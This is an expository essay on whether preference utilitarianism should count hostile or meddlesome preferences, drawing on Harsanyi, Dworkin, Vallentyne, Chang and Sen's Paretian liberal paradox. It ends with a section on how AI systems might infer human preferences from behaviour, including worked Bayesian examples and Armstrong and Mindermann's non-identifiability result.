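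Hart describes a different white man, who wants a law school to exclude black applicants only because he would then have a better chance of getting in. Dworkin counts this as a personal preference, because the man considers the other applicants only as they affect his own goals. The excluded applicants lose just as much as if he had hated them. The thief's preference is personal for the same reason.

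Dworkin proposed rights to protect the liberties that external preferences were most likely to defeat. He didn't expect officials to sort preferences one at a time, because a ballot doesn't record why someone voted for a law. Hart found the proposal paradoxical, because people would lose these rights as their society became more tolerant and its prejudices faded. He also pointed out that selfish preferences can threaten the same liberties, for instance when people want to suppress speech that might hurt their business.

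### Keeping love and removing hatred

Russell's proposal would exclude hostile preferences but still count the mother's love. The slides for his *Provably Beneficial AI* recommend, in a single line, setting "negative-altruism preferences" to zero, and list sadism, pride and envy as examples. In his book, Russell is more hesitant. He quotes Harsanyi's argument about goodwill and suggests that designers of intelligent machines could reasonably, if cautiously, weight the count against such preferences. He doesn't mean to exclude ordinary greed, as when Alice is content for Bob's share to shrink so that hers can grow.

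Under this rule, the mother's second job raises the total by 7, and the burglar's weight goes from −1 back to 1. The rule stops dislike from lowering a person's weight, but people with friends still count for more than people without them. In the earlier example, a doctor has one dose of a painkiller, which would spare Bob 10 units of suffering or Carol 6. Once the doctor ignores the five people who dislike Bob, his relief counts as 10 again. But if Carol has two friends at +0.5, her relief counts as 12 and she gets the dose, whereas under Dworkin's rule Bob would get it.

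It seems right to count the mother's love but wrong to let Carol's friends decide who gets the painkiller. One difference, which none of these rules reflects, is that the mother herself loses out because of her love, while Bob loses out because Carol is popular.

Hatred can also be hard to separate from love. Russell notes that an Alice who cares a lot about Bob but envies him may be hard to distinguish from an Alice who cares about him only a little. A small calculation shows how hard. Suppose that Alice cares about Bob's well-being with a coefficient of 0.32 and envies his lead over her with a coefficient of 0.2. Her utility is

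w(Alice) + 0.32 × w(Bob) − 0.2 × [w(Bob) − w(Alice)] = 1.2 × [w(Alice) + 0.1 × w(Bob)]

Multiplying a utility function by 1.2 doesn't change any choice, so the envious woman behaves exactly like a woman who has no envy and cares about Bob with a coefficient of 0.1. If we remove the envy, the first woman's coefficient rises to 0.32 and the second's stays at 0.1, but no choice either of them makes between her own well-being and Bob's could show which woman is which. Setting only negative coefficients to zero changes nothing, because both women's overall coefficients are small and positive. Russell also worries that pride and envy, especially in milder forms such as self-respect and admiration for others, may be essential to people's self-esteem.

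Ng's rule avoids some of these problems by counting a person's concern for others only as far as it affects his or her own welfare. The mother's delight when her daughter does well counts, and so does her grief if her daughter dies. But if her wish for her daughter's good makes no difference to her own welfare, it doesn't count separately.

Ng's rule also implies that a sadist who walks past a torture without noticing it gains nothing, even though he wants the victim to suffer. If he watches and enjoys it, the rule gives us no reason to ignore that pleasure. The rule therefore excludes gains that count only under a preference theory, but leaves in the sadistic pleasures that already troubled hedonists.

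### Punishment, unequal pay and a race

The rules give clear answers about sadism, but other preferences are harder to classify. A householder who wants a burglar imprisoned may only want to be safe, and all the rules count that preference. She may also believe that burglars deserve to suffer, or she may hate this one. Edge distinguishes spite from the willingness to punish people who violate social norms, and treats such punishment as prosocial. Harsanyi lists resentment but doesn't say whether a sense of justice is a form of it. Dworkin and Russell would exclude her wish for the burglar to suffer, whichever of these motives is behind it.

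A utilitarian who excludes this wish would still punish the burglar, because punishment that deters burglars also serves people's personal preferences for keeping their property. But she would stop when more suffering no longer made anyone safer. Someone who believes wrongdoers deserve to suffer might fairly object that this is a view about justice, not a grudge. But if she expects the strength of her belief to add weight to the case for his suffering, she is asking for the same thing as the hateful householder.

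Envy and a complaint of unfairness can also look alike. Suppose that Alice earns $15 an hour and Bob earns $20 for the same work. Whether she is envious or fair-minded, she may prefer that Bob's pay come down. We can tell which she is by swapping their wages. If she is envious, she will be content to earn more than Bob, but if she is fair-minded, she will still object. Harsanyi's list excludes only the envious wish. Her motive makes no difference under the other rules, though all of them count her wish for a raise.

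A runner who wants to win a race wants everyone else to lose it. Russell calls an Olympic medal a positional good because part of its value lies in being ahead of others. If the losers are all pleased with their times and go out to celebrate, a runner who only wanted to win won't mind, but one who wanted to humiliate them will be disappointed. A rule that excludes hostile preferences should therefore still count the wish to win, as long as it defines hostility in terms of other people's well-being. If an analyst judged how well off the losers were by where they finished, the rule would wrongly treat the runner's ambition as spite.

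This table shows whether each preference counts:

| Preference | Harsanyi's list | Dworkin's rule | Ng's rule | Negative coefficients set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sadist's wish for pain | No | No | Only his enjoyment | No |
| The thief's wish for money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mother's love | Yes | No | Only her joy or grief | Yes |
| A wish for a criminal to suffer | Not if it is resentment | No | Only the satisfaction it brings | No |
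| A wish, out of envy, for Bob to earn less | No | No | Only her distress | No |
| A wish, out of fairness, for Bob to earn less | Yes | No | Only her distress | No |
| A wish to win a race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless she wants the losers to suffer |

All four rules count the thief's preference, because he wants money and not his victim's loss. So the secret theft still raises the total even when hostile preferences are excluded.

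The same is true of much more serious harms. A slaveholder who wanted cheap labour and was indifferent to the suffering of the people he enslaved had the same type of preference as the thief. A utilitarian can still condemn slavery, but only by weighing the enslaved people's losses against the slaveholder's profits, and she must count those profits in full.

### Disco or opera

These rules either count a preference or ignore it. In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Vallentyne (1991) looks for something in between. He calls welfare "unauthorized" when it comes from a suspect source, such as malice or meddling, but he doesn't try to settle which sources are suspect.

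In his main example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. Robert likes both equally, but Maria likes only disco. Robert also enjoys making Maria listen to music she dislikes, so playing opera gives him an extra 60 units. In a second version, Maria has a meddlesome wish for Robert to listen to opera, which is so strong that she gets 70 units from opera overall.

| | Disco: Robert + Maria | Opera: Robert + Maria |
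|---|---|---|
| First version, counting everything | 60 + 60 = 120 | 120 + 0 = 120 |
| Second version, counting everything | 60 + 60 = 120 | 120 + 70 = 190 |
| Both versions, without suspect welfare | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 0 = 60 |

If we count everything in the first version, the two options tie, and Robert may play opera. Vallentyne thinks this is wrong, because Maria would lose all her enjoyment just so that Robert could enjoy her frustration. If we ignore suspect welfare, disco wins easily. But disco also wins in the second version, even though both of them would rather have opera, so Vallentyne concludes that we should discount suspect welfare but not ignore it.

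His method has two steps. First, we find the option that would be best if suspect welfare didn't count, and rule out any option that would leave someone worse off, all things considered, than that one would. Then we choose the remaining option with the highest total, including suspect welfare. In the first version, disco is best without the suspect welfare, and opera would leave Maria with 0 instead of 60, so we rule opera out. In the second, opera leaves nobody worse off than disco would, so we keep it and choose it for its higher total.

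Vallentyne then adds jazz, which neither of them likes. Robert would get 50 from Maria's frustration, and Maria would get 150, mostly from making Robert listen to it. Jazz has the highest total, 200, but gives Robert 10 less than disco would, so the method rules it out and chooses opera. Vallentyne admits that this may look too strict if many people would gain a lot and one person would lose very little. He replies that the gains come from sources such as malice or racism, and that in real life the people who gain could nearly always compensate the person who loses.

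The compromise gives a good result when everyone prefers the same thing, but it still counts hostile preferences whenever satisfying them does no harm by this standard. For example, the superhero must injure one of two equally guilty men and hates one of them. If we ignore his hatred, the two options are equally good, so the method rules out neither. It then counts all preferences, including his hatred, and he has to injure the man he hates.

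An example in Vallentyne's appendix leads to a stranger result. Three people care only about how far each of them is ahead of the poorest. They can have either $60 each or $60, $40 and $30. Nobody is ahead under the equal split, so each of them gets nothing from it when all preferences are counted. The unequal split leaves nobody worse off by that measure and gives the two richer people something to be proud of. The method therefore chooses it, although it gives nobody more money and leaves two of them with less.

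A supporter of complete exclusion can explain the opera case without counting malice. Maria is free to agree to opera, and if she does, her agreement means that Robert doesn't wrong her by playing it. On this view, the superhero's hatred still doesn't count, because neither of the guilty men has agreed to let it determine the outcome.

### The ground for exclusion

A preference theorist would like her reason for excluding a preference to come from people's preferences too. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (1995) argues that theorists who want to protect people from sadists and meddlers turn to rights too quickly, and should first see whether they can launder the preferences. He thinks they hesitate because they usually treat preferences as a bare ranking and ignore what underlies it. A starving man's gain from a meal then looks the same as his gain from someone else's pain.

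A person's ranking depends partly on what he thinks of his own desires. A man may enjoy hearing about his brother's failures but wish he didn't, just as Jack the smoker wishes he had no desire to smoke. If we ignore the man's enjoyment, we are following his own judgement about which of his desires should prevail. Much everyday envy is probably like this, so laundering preferences can remove some hostility without adding any moral principle.

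Leaving out the preferences that people disown removes their hostility only if they are ashamed of it. The ideally consistent Caligula wants to be cruel and would disown nothing. A soldier who has learned to despise pity might disown his compassion, which would then be left out.

She could appeal instead to everyone else's preferences, since most people surely want society to ignore sadists. But that is a preference about how society should treat other people, so Dworkin's rule would exclude it. This appeal would also protect victims only as long as most people sided with them.

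A better argument resembles the case for a public rule against theft. If a government gives people more of what they want when they hate their neighbours more, it rewards them for hating. Suppose that ten people each have a coefficient of −0.1 towards Bob, so that his well-being has no net weight. If they make themselves hate him more, and each coefficient falls to −0.2, his weight falls to −1 and officials will start to harm him. A public rule that hatred counts for nothing removes this incentive, and it may satisfy more preferences in the long run.

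This is probably the best reason for exclusion that stays within preference utilitarianism, and it works well for governments. It is less convincing for a single sadist whose victim's pain never becomes public. Nobody else learns to hate because he got what he wanted, so his satisfaction still has value, just as the secret thief's gain did.

The theorist needs a separate moral principle to say that even then the sadist's satisfaction has no moral value. Harsanyi's principle is goodwill, and Dworkin's is equality. Sen and Williams point out that anyone who values personal preferences above external ones has rejected welfarism, and therefore utilitarianism, even if utility still has a special role in her theory. In such a theory, two situations can give each person the same amount of utility and yet differ in value because of where the utility comes from.

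Some economists respond by changing what they mean by utility. J. A. Mirrlees suggests ignoring some of the effects on Mr A of what Ms B reads, if Mr A could just decide not to be unhappy about it, and defends a "rather elastic" sense of the word. Peter Hammond goes further and uses "utility" for a measure that he says may bear little relation to people's preferences. These may be good ways to judge policies. But if the measure has little to do with what people prefer, using it means giving up the preference theory of value, even if the measure is still called utility.

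A theorist who excludes hostile preferences can still say that it is good for the sadist to get what he wants. She doesn't need an expert to tell her which lives are worthwhile, and she can include the wishes of people who want to eat spinach or count blades of grass. But she gives up the claim that the strength of a preference always determines how much it matters.

She also has a good reason to give this up. People usually want to count everyone's preferences because they think everyone matters. A sadist wants it to be good that his victim is badly off, and if we count his wish, we treat the victim's suffering as partly good because he wants it. A democracy faces a similar choice when a majority votes to take away a minority's right to vote. It can refuse to carry out that decision and still claim to give everyone an equal vote, because the refusal protects the equal vote. Similarly, a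 theory that counts everyone's good can leave out the wish that someone's good should count as bad.

This defence doesn't apply to the thief, because wanting money isn't a view about how much anyone matters. To exclude his gain, she would need a principle about ownership. She can't reject such a principle merely because it doesn't come from preferences, since she has already accepted one that doesn't. Her best reply is probably that people can't say who should own what until they compare how different rules of ownership would affect everyone, whereas they can know that the victim matters as much as the sadist without comparing anything.

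## When unanimous preference conflicts with liberty or fairness

A theorist who refuses to count hostile preferences may have to choose an outcome that nobody wants. Suppose two neighbours, Adam and Ben, dislike each other, and their town must choose between two policies. Under policy x, each man gets 1 unit of utility from his own life and 3 from the other's setback. Under policy y, each gets 2 from his own life and nothing from the other's.

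| | Adam | Ben | Total, counting everything | Total, without hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy x | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Policy y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Both men prefer x, so x is better by the Pareto principle. But if their hostility doesn't count, y is better. The theorist can't accept both conclusions.

Excluding hostile preferences usually protects a victim from someone who wishes him ill. Here each man is both victim and enemy, and each would accept his own setback to see the other's, so it is hard to say on whose behalf the town would be choosing y.

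She could apply the Pareto principle only to the preferences that remain once hostility is removed. Each man gets more from his own life under y, so the conflict disappears. But Adam and Ben both want x, so it would be strange to tell them that they unanimously prefer y.

### The penny argument

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (1999), in *The Conflict Between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle*, argue that anyone who gives weight to fairness must sometimes favour a legal rule that makes everyone worse off. They think such conflicts discredit much moral thinking about law. They use "fairness" for any consideration that matters apart from people's well-being, except concern about how income is distributed, so the term covers a rule against counting hostile preferences.

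Their simplest argument is about people who are all in the same position, as Adam and Ben are. If a fairness principle leads such people to a policy with lower total well-being, each of them must be worse off by the same amount. Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, think these cases are especially important because many tests of impartiality, such as the Golden Rule, involve imagining people in similar positions.

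Their second argument also covers people in different positions. It uses a tiny saving, such as a penny for each person. We can restate it by giving the town a third policy, z, under which each man gets 4 from his own life and nothing from the other's setback. Each man is exactly as well off under z as under x, but if we leave out hostility, the two men's total is 8 under z and 2 under x. Now suppose the town improves x slightly, so that each man gets another 0.01 from his own life. Both men prefer the improved x to z by 0.01, but without hostility the total is still higher under z, at 8 compared with 2.02.

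If it matters that people don't benefit from each other's misfortunes, then an extra 0.01 shouldn't make up for it when they do. So z should still rank above the improved x, although both men would be worse off with z. The same argument works against any other consideration that has weight of its own, because one can always imagine two outcomes in which each person is as well off in one as in the other, and then add a penny for everybody to the less fair one.

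Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the law should aim only at well-being, and they would count even a sadist's satisfaction. They also warn that if we ignore his pleasure in hurting people, he will look worse off than he is, and a theory that gives more to the badly off might then award him extra money, some of which he could spend on hurting people. Someone who opposes counting sadistic pleasure as a reason to allow harm can answer this objection. She can agree that the pleasure makes him better off, and consider it when deciding how much help he needs, while denying that it is a reason to let him hurt anyone.

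### A right to a fair outcome

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang wants to exclude people's preferences about how others should live or fare while keeping the Pareto principle. He first ranks the outcomes without those preferences. Each person has a right to the top outcome in this ranking, but can waive it. If everyone prefers some other outcome, they all waive their rights and that outcome ranks higher. If there are several such outcomes, Chang uses the original ranking to choose among them, and he repeats the process until no further change would be better for everybody.

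Adam and Ben each have a right to y. Both prefer x, so both waive the right, and x is the better policy. But suppose only Adam is hostile. Policy x then gives him 4 and Ben 1, while y still gives each of them 2. A utilitarian who counts everything picks x, by 5 to 4. On Chang's theory y is better, because Ben won't waive his right to it.

This resembles Vallentyne's way of choosing between disco and opera, but it doesn't require the superhero to injure the man he hates. His two options rank equally if his hatred is set aside, and on Chang's theory they stay equal, because the hated man doesn't agree to be the one who gets hurt.

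Chang accepts that Kaplow and Shavell's proof is valid but rejects one of its assumptions, continuity. Roughly, continuity means that a tiny improvement in an outcome can't move it above outcomes that were clearly better. Chang's theory allows such a change in ranking. When x, y and z are available, z is the best policy, but if each man gets another 0.01 under x, x becomes the best.

Kaplow and Shavell think this makes fairness trivial. Chang has to accept any outcome, however unfair, if everyone gains a billionth of a cent, and they don't see why anyone who took fairness seriously would agree. Chang answers that a tiny difference can be decisive in any theory that gives one principle absolute priority over another, such as the rule of helping the worst-off person first and considering the second worst-off only to break a tie.

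A better answer is that the billionth of a cent is decisive only if everyone gains it. If Ben loses a cent and Adam gains enormous malicious pleasure, Chang still protects Ben. So fairness matters a great deal in his theory, but only when people's interests conflict. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that a penny more or less for one person should change the basis of a decision. Chang replies that the penny can determine whether anyone is sacrificed to other people's preferences.

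This is convincing for hostile preferences, since the reason to exclude them was to protect their targets. It is less convincing for principles that don't exist to protect anyone in particular. Someone who believes that a murderer deserves to suffer may still believe it even if everybody, including the victim's family, would rather save the cost of prison. Under Chang's theory, she would have to give up that belief whenever everyone preferred otherwise.

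Kaplow and Shavell also doubt that any fairness is left in Chang's theory once he has removed every conflict with the Pareto principle. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), Chang replies that he is not a welfarist by the standard definition, because he ranks z above the original x even though Adam and Ben each get 4 from both.

### The prude and the book

Chang's theory borrows from an older debate about liberty. Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) starts from the complaint that majority voting can be illiberal. You should be free to choose whether to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of your neighbours have a preference about it. Sen showed that even a very modest commitment to such freedoms can conflict with the Pareto principle.

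His example is the original version of the dispute between Mr A and Ms B. A prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them, and there are three possible outcomes:

- o: nobody reads it;
- p: the prude reads it;
- l: the lewd man reads it.

The prude would most like nobody to read the book (o). Failing that, he would rather read it himself (p) than have the lewd man read it (l), because he dislikes the thought of the lewd man enjoying it. The lewd man likes p best, then l, then o. He would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy the prude's embarrassment even more.

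Suppose we want to rank these outcomes for the two men together. The only difference between l and o is whether the lewd man reads the book. That is his business and he wants to read it, so l is better than o. The only difference between o and p is whether the prude reads it. That is his business and he doesn't want to, so o is better than p. But both men prefer p to l, so by the Pareto principle p is better than l.

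Now l is better than o, o is better than p, and p is better than l. Whichever outcome we choose, another one is better.

The argument uses only the order in which each man ranks the outcomes, not the strength of his preferences. So it doesn't help to say that one man has more at stake, as utilitarians do when they compare a victim with a sadist. A sceptic who thinks we can't compare different people's preferences has the same problem.

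A preference utilitarian avoids the cycle because she doesn't accept that each man should decide what he himself reads. Suppose that each man gets 10 from the outcome he likes best, 6 from the second and 0 from the third. The total is 16 if the prude reads the book (p), 10 if nobody does (o) and 6 if the lewd man does (l), so she wants the prude to read it. If the prude can't read it because he has lost his glasses, she wants nobody to read it, even though the lewd man would like to and the prude would never have to look at it. Her ranking is consistent, but it gives neither man control over what he reads.

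If she excludes preferences about other people's reading, l becomes the best outcome. Each man then does as he likes with his own time, but both men prefer p to l. This is the same conflict as the one between Adam and Ben, but without numbers.

### Waiving the right to choose

The philosopher Allan Gibbard's solution, as Chang describes it, is to let people waive their rights. The prude has a right not to read the book. But if both men use their rights, the lewd man will read it, which is the outcome the prude likes least. So the prude waives his right, p becomes the best outcome, and the cycle disappears. Chang extends this idea from personal liberties to fairness in general.

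Sen objects that under this system personal rights always give way to the Pareto principle. Chang replies that a person's rights give way only to that person's own stronger wishes. The prude, for example, gives up his choice over his own reading only because he cares more about what the other man reads.

A stranger consequence is that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on whether a third is possible, even when the third doesn't happen. Chang imagines that the only copy of the book is in a language that the lewd man can't read. Then l is impossible, and o is better than p because the prude doesn't want to read the book. If the lewd man finds a dictionary, he could read the book, so the prude reads it to stop him. Now p is better than o, although neither outcome has changed.

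Chang thinks this is reasonable, because the prude has a motive to waive his right only when the threat of l is real. Kaplow and Shavell call the position absurd, because people might spend money on making an option available just to change the decision. The lewd man might buy the dictionary with no intention of reading the book himself, only so that the prude has to read it.

They add an example about Bill, the richest and most unpleasant person in a society where everyone else is close to starvation. One reform would cost him a cent and violate one of his rights in a trivial way, but would make everyone else much better off. Bill won't waive his right, so things stay as they are. Now suppose a second reform becomes possible that violates nobody's rights but costs Bill far more and helps the others less. It is still better than starvation, so it ranks above leaving things alone. But everyone,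 including Bill, prefers the first reform to the second, so society should now adopt the first reform, which it rejected when the second was impossible.

This example is slightly unfair to Chang, because it assumes a theory of fairness that protects Bill's cent while others go hungry. If we counted everyone's preferences about their own lives, as Chang suggests, the first reform would win from the start. But he can't avoid the problem with the dictionary in the same way. He acknowledges that anyone who normally lets people decide what they read, and always defers to unanimous preferences, must let seemingly irrelevant options reverse some rankings.

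How bad this is depends on what the ranking is for. A ranking used to predict which bargain two people will strike should depend on what they can threaten each other with. But a dictionary shouldn't affect a ranking meant to show which of two outcomes is better.

### Leaving it to a contract

Perhaps no one needs to rank the outcomes, because the two men can make a deal in which the prude promises to read the book and the lewd man promises not to. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that liberalism protects people's private choices against unwanted interference, "not against use in trading with others". Gibbard likewise thought it might be too paternalistic to stop people from making a bargain they all want.

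The prude's promise is hard to enforce. Once the lewd man has given up the book, the prude would most like to leave it unread, and Sen points out that the lewd man may have no way to ensure that the prude reads it. Somebody could sit beside the prude and test him on each chapter, but enforcing such contracts would invade people's privacy. Chang replies that this is a practical problem, and that we can still ask whether the deal would be good if the men could carry it out. That is fair, but the practical problem matters to anyone who hoped that contracts would make the moral question unnecessary.

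Sen also thinks the men might refuse to trade because they believe in minding their own business, even if both would be happier with p. Chang answers that if one of them refuses on principle, then they don't both prefer p, all things considered, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply.

Sen and Chang disagree here about what a preference is. Sen wants to keep a person's desires separate from his moral commitments, whereas Chang looks at what the person would choose after taking everything into account. Chang's answer seems natural for a preference theorist. Jack the smoker prefers to quit despite his craving, and in the same way, a lewd man who decides to leave the prude alone prefers to do so, even though he would love to embarrass him.

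### Limiting meddlesome preferences

Another way out, associated with Julian Blau, is to limit meddlesome preferences. Roughly, a person's preferences are meddlesome if he cares more about someone else's private business than about his own. We can tell this from his ranking alone. The prude ranks o first, p second and l last. The gap between o and l, which differ only in what the other man reads, therefore contains the gap between o and p, which differ only in what the prude reads.

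Suppose that the prude is less of a meddler and ranks the outcomes o, l, p. He still dislikes the lewd man reading the book, but he dislikes reading it himself even more. He no longer prefers p to l, so the two men no longer agree on anything that conflicts with their liberties, and the best outcome is l. The cycle would also disappear if the lewd man alone stopped meddling and ranked the outcomes l, p, o. The cycle arises only when both men care more about each other's reading than about their own.

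This explains well where the trouble comes from, but not what to do about two people who really are meddlesome. It would be false to assume that such people don't exist, and if we disregard their meddlesome preferences, we get l, which both of them like less than p.

The assumption is also a weak basis for freedom. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account, people are free only if others lack the power to interfere with them at will. A man whose neighbours could control his reading, but don't want to, isn't free in this sense. Christian List argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that Pettit's account faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that republicans can't easily escape it by restricting the preferences people may have.

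Sen noticed that a single liberal is enough to prevent the conflict. Suppose a third person believes that everyone should choose their own reading, and so prefers l to p. Then the preference for p over l is no longer unanimous, and the Pareto principle doesn't apply. Chang thinks that a large society will nearly always include somebody like this, so the conflict will rarely arise in practice.

In the basic version of Chang's theory, people can waive their right to the fair outcome only if everyone agrees, which gives a lot of power to a stranger. If the third person objects, l remains the best outcome, even though the two men affected both want p. Chang says one could relax the requirement, but then one has to decide whose objections matter, and the third person's wish is about other people's reading, just like the wishes that caused the problem.

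### When unanimity is not enough

Sen himself would sometimes give up the Pareto principle. He sees something very important in the idea that a community shouldn't reject what all its members prefer, but he thinks it matters why they prefer it. The prude and the lewd man both prefer p to l only because each wants to control what the other reads, and Sen doesn't think this is enough to make p better. Sen and Williams argue more generally that if rights are valuable in themselves, we may have to reject a principle based only on what people prefer.

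The drawback of l is that it leaves both men with an outcome they would gladly exchange. Chang borrows J. J. C. Smart's phrase "rule worship" for following a rule when nobody benefits from it. He also finds it illiberal to overrule two people because we disapprove of their motives, when neither objects.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Sen accepts that people should generally be free to trade rights of this kind. He does not want to forbid the bargain between the prude and the lewd man. He denies only that their shared preference automatically makes p the better outcome. A preference theorist who excludes hostile preferences can say the same about Adam and Ben. Their agreement on x is a good reason to let them have it, but the pleasure each takes in the other's setback doesn't make x better than y.

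She therefore gives up the Pareto principle as a claim about which outcomes are better, and Harsanyi relied on that principle to derive the sum of everyone's utilities. She could still apply his theorem to the preferences left after removing the hostile ones, but she would need an independent reason for removing them.

It also means she needs the two men's agreement, and a preference isn't an agreement. If Adam and Ben come to the town hall together and ask for x, each has accepted his own setback. But suppose an official has only watched them quarrel over the fence for years, and correctly concludes that each would accept a setback to see the other suffer one. The official knows what they prefer, but neither man has waived anything.

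## Inferring preferences from people who harm others

A machine that learns what people want by watching them is in the same position as the official who watches Adam and Ben quarrel. Russell recommends building such machines, and gives three principles for their design in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

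Human behaviour includes theft. In *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, an online discussion, a retired man who writes science fiction worries that a machine that learns from what people do will learn to lie, steal and cheat. Someone replied that learning that people steal need not give a machine any inclination to steal. That is true, but "learning" could mean any of three things here:

- predicting that someone will steal;
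- inferring what she wants when she steals;
- adopting what she wants as a goal.

A shop's camera system might pick out likely shoplifters from the way they move, without any information about their motives. A detective can work out a thief's motive without sharing it. Even if a machine adopted a thief's desire for money, it would aim for her to have money, rather than to have money itself. It could achieve this by finding her a job or by emptying somebody else's account.

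Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers give a machine a reward function, which scores what it does, and the machine learns by trial and error to get a high total score. Inverse methods start with someone's behaviour and work back to a reward function that would explain it. Russell prefers a version called an assistance game, in which the person knows the machine is there and can try to teach it what she wants or, presumably, to mislead it.

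People make mistakes, so programmers usually assume that a person chooses better options more often, but not always. In the most common model, the probability that she chooses option a is proportional to

e^(β × U(a))

where U(a) is the utility of the option to her and β measures how reliably she chooses what she prefers. If β is zero, she chooses at random. If it is very high, she almost always chooses the best option.

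### Ann and the wallet

Suppose Ann can take a stranger's wallet, which would raise her well-being by 5 and lower the owner's by 5. In the linear model, taking the wallet gives her a utility of 5 − 5c, where c is her coefficient on the owner's well-being, and doing nothing gives her 0. The machine starts with three equally likely possibilities: Ann doesn't care about the owner, she wants him to do badly, or she cares about him half as much as she cares about herself. Let β be 0.5.

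| | Indifferent (c = 0) | Malicious (c = −1) | Caring (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of taking the wallet | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Chance that she takes it | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Probability after she takes it | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Probability after she also spares his property | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The machine gets the third row by multiplying each starting probability by the chance in the second row, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. It learns very little from the theft, because Ann would probably have taken the wallet whichever of the three she was.

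In the last row, Ann then has a chance to destroy something else worth 5 to the owner, with no gain to herself, and doesn't do it. A malicious Ann would have held back only about 8% of the time, so the machine can nearly rule out malice. The money-burning experiments similarly gave people a chance to hurt someone for no profit. One flaw in the model is that it implies an indifferent Ann would destroy the property half the time, when in reality she probably wouldn't bother.

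So far, the machine has known that the wallet is worth 5 to Ann. Suppose it doesn't know this. The wallet might be worth 7.5 to Ann if she is indifferent, 10 if she is caring but badly needs the money, or 2.5 if she is malicious. Her utility from taking it is 7.5 in all three cases, so she is equally likely to take it in each. However often the machine watches her make this choice, it can't tell whether her motive is greed, need or malice.

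Watching more thefts can make the machine's inference less accurate. Suppose the machine knows that each wallet is worth 5 to Ann, and it sees her take ten in a row. If it assumes a β of 0.5, the probability that she is malicious rises to 0.64, because an indifferent Ann should have left about one wallet in thirteen. If it assumes a β of 2, an indifferent Ann hardly ever leaves a wallet, and all three probabilities stay close to a third. So the machine could mistake an indifferent Ann for a malicious one just because its programmers underestimated how reliably she acts on her preferences.

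The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Staněk and colleagues classified only 1.7% of their students as spiteful. If the machine starts with a 2% probability of malice and divides the rest equally among the other possibilities, ten thefts raise the probability of malice only to about 7%. This seems much more reasonable, although students' decisions about a stranger's pocket money may not be a good guide to thieves' motives.

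### Obedience under threat

Now suppose a police officer is standing by the wallet, and the punishment for taking it would lower Ann's utility by 20. She leaves it alone. Even a malicious Ann would leave it more than 99% of the time, since taking it would give her a utility of 10 − 20 = −10. So the three probabilities stay at about a third each, and her obedience gives almost no evidence that she cares about the owner.

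A machine that failed to notice the officer would treat her restraint as a free choice and raise its probability that she cares about the owner from 0.33 to 0.73. It would then predict that she would leave wallets alone when nobody was watching, and it would often be wrong.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that circumstances can make people act in ways that don't match their values, and that the people who train AI systems may know nothing about those circumstances. This can matter a great deal when some people have power over others. An enslaved man obeys an overseer because he is threatened with the whip, not because he cares about the slaveholder's profits. A machine that ignored the threat might infer that he wanted to work, and then help the slaveholder get more work out of him.

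### Any motive fits the behaviour

These calculations assume that β is positive, so that Ann tends to choose what she prefers. If β were −0.5, she would tend to choose what she likes least. Taking the wallet would then be evidence that she cared about the owner, because she gets the least out of stealing from him if she cares about him. The probability that she cares would rise to 0.73. It is hard to say what in Ann's behaviour rules out this explanation, even though nobody would take it seriously.

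Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that nothing does. They divide a person into a reward function, R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, p, which turns her wants into actions. Her behaviour is then p(R). The machine observes only the behaviour and has to work out both p and R. But for any R at all, there is some planner that leads to exactly the same behaviour. Here are three explanations that fit everything Ann has ever done:

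- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to do the opposite, and she always chooses the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and she would act this way whatever she wanted.

More observation won't help, because the proof already assumes that the machine knows what Ann would do in every situation.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Any explanation of Ann must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, and the three above contain little else. A realistic explanation would also describe her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate. A rule that favours simplicity therefore tends to favour the wrong explanations.

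They admit that their case for the complexity of realistic explanations is mostly informal, but another of their results doesn't depend on it. If we reverse both the wants and the planner in the true explanation, we get another that is about as simple and fits the behavior equally well. Caligula could be a skilled torturer who wants people to suffer, or a humanitarian who wants to relieve suffering and always does the opposite of what would help.

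People interpret each other all the time and often agree, so they must be using something besides observation and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann say they use normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. They think it would take far too long to list all such assumptions by hand.

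In a blog post, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that preferences are an interpretation of behaviour, not a fact about the world. He says an AI could predict everyone perfectly and still conclude that humans are fully rational, and that it would not be wrong. A commenter, Veedrac, replied that he really does prefer a happy and meaningful life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied this would be making a factual mistake. He compared preferences with temperature. We can measure temperature on any scale, even one that gives hotter things lower numbers, but some things are still hotter than others.

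A preference theorist has to agree with Veedrac, because if what people prefer were only a matter of interpretation, what is good for them would be too. She can still accept the theorem, because it is about behaviour, and there is more to a preference than behaviour. Jack the smoker's preference for quitting, for example, depends partly on what he thinks of his own craving. But she must then accept that a machine can't learn what people prefer from their behaviour alone, and that it also needs some assumptions about how their minds work.

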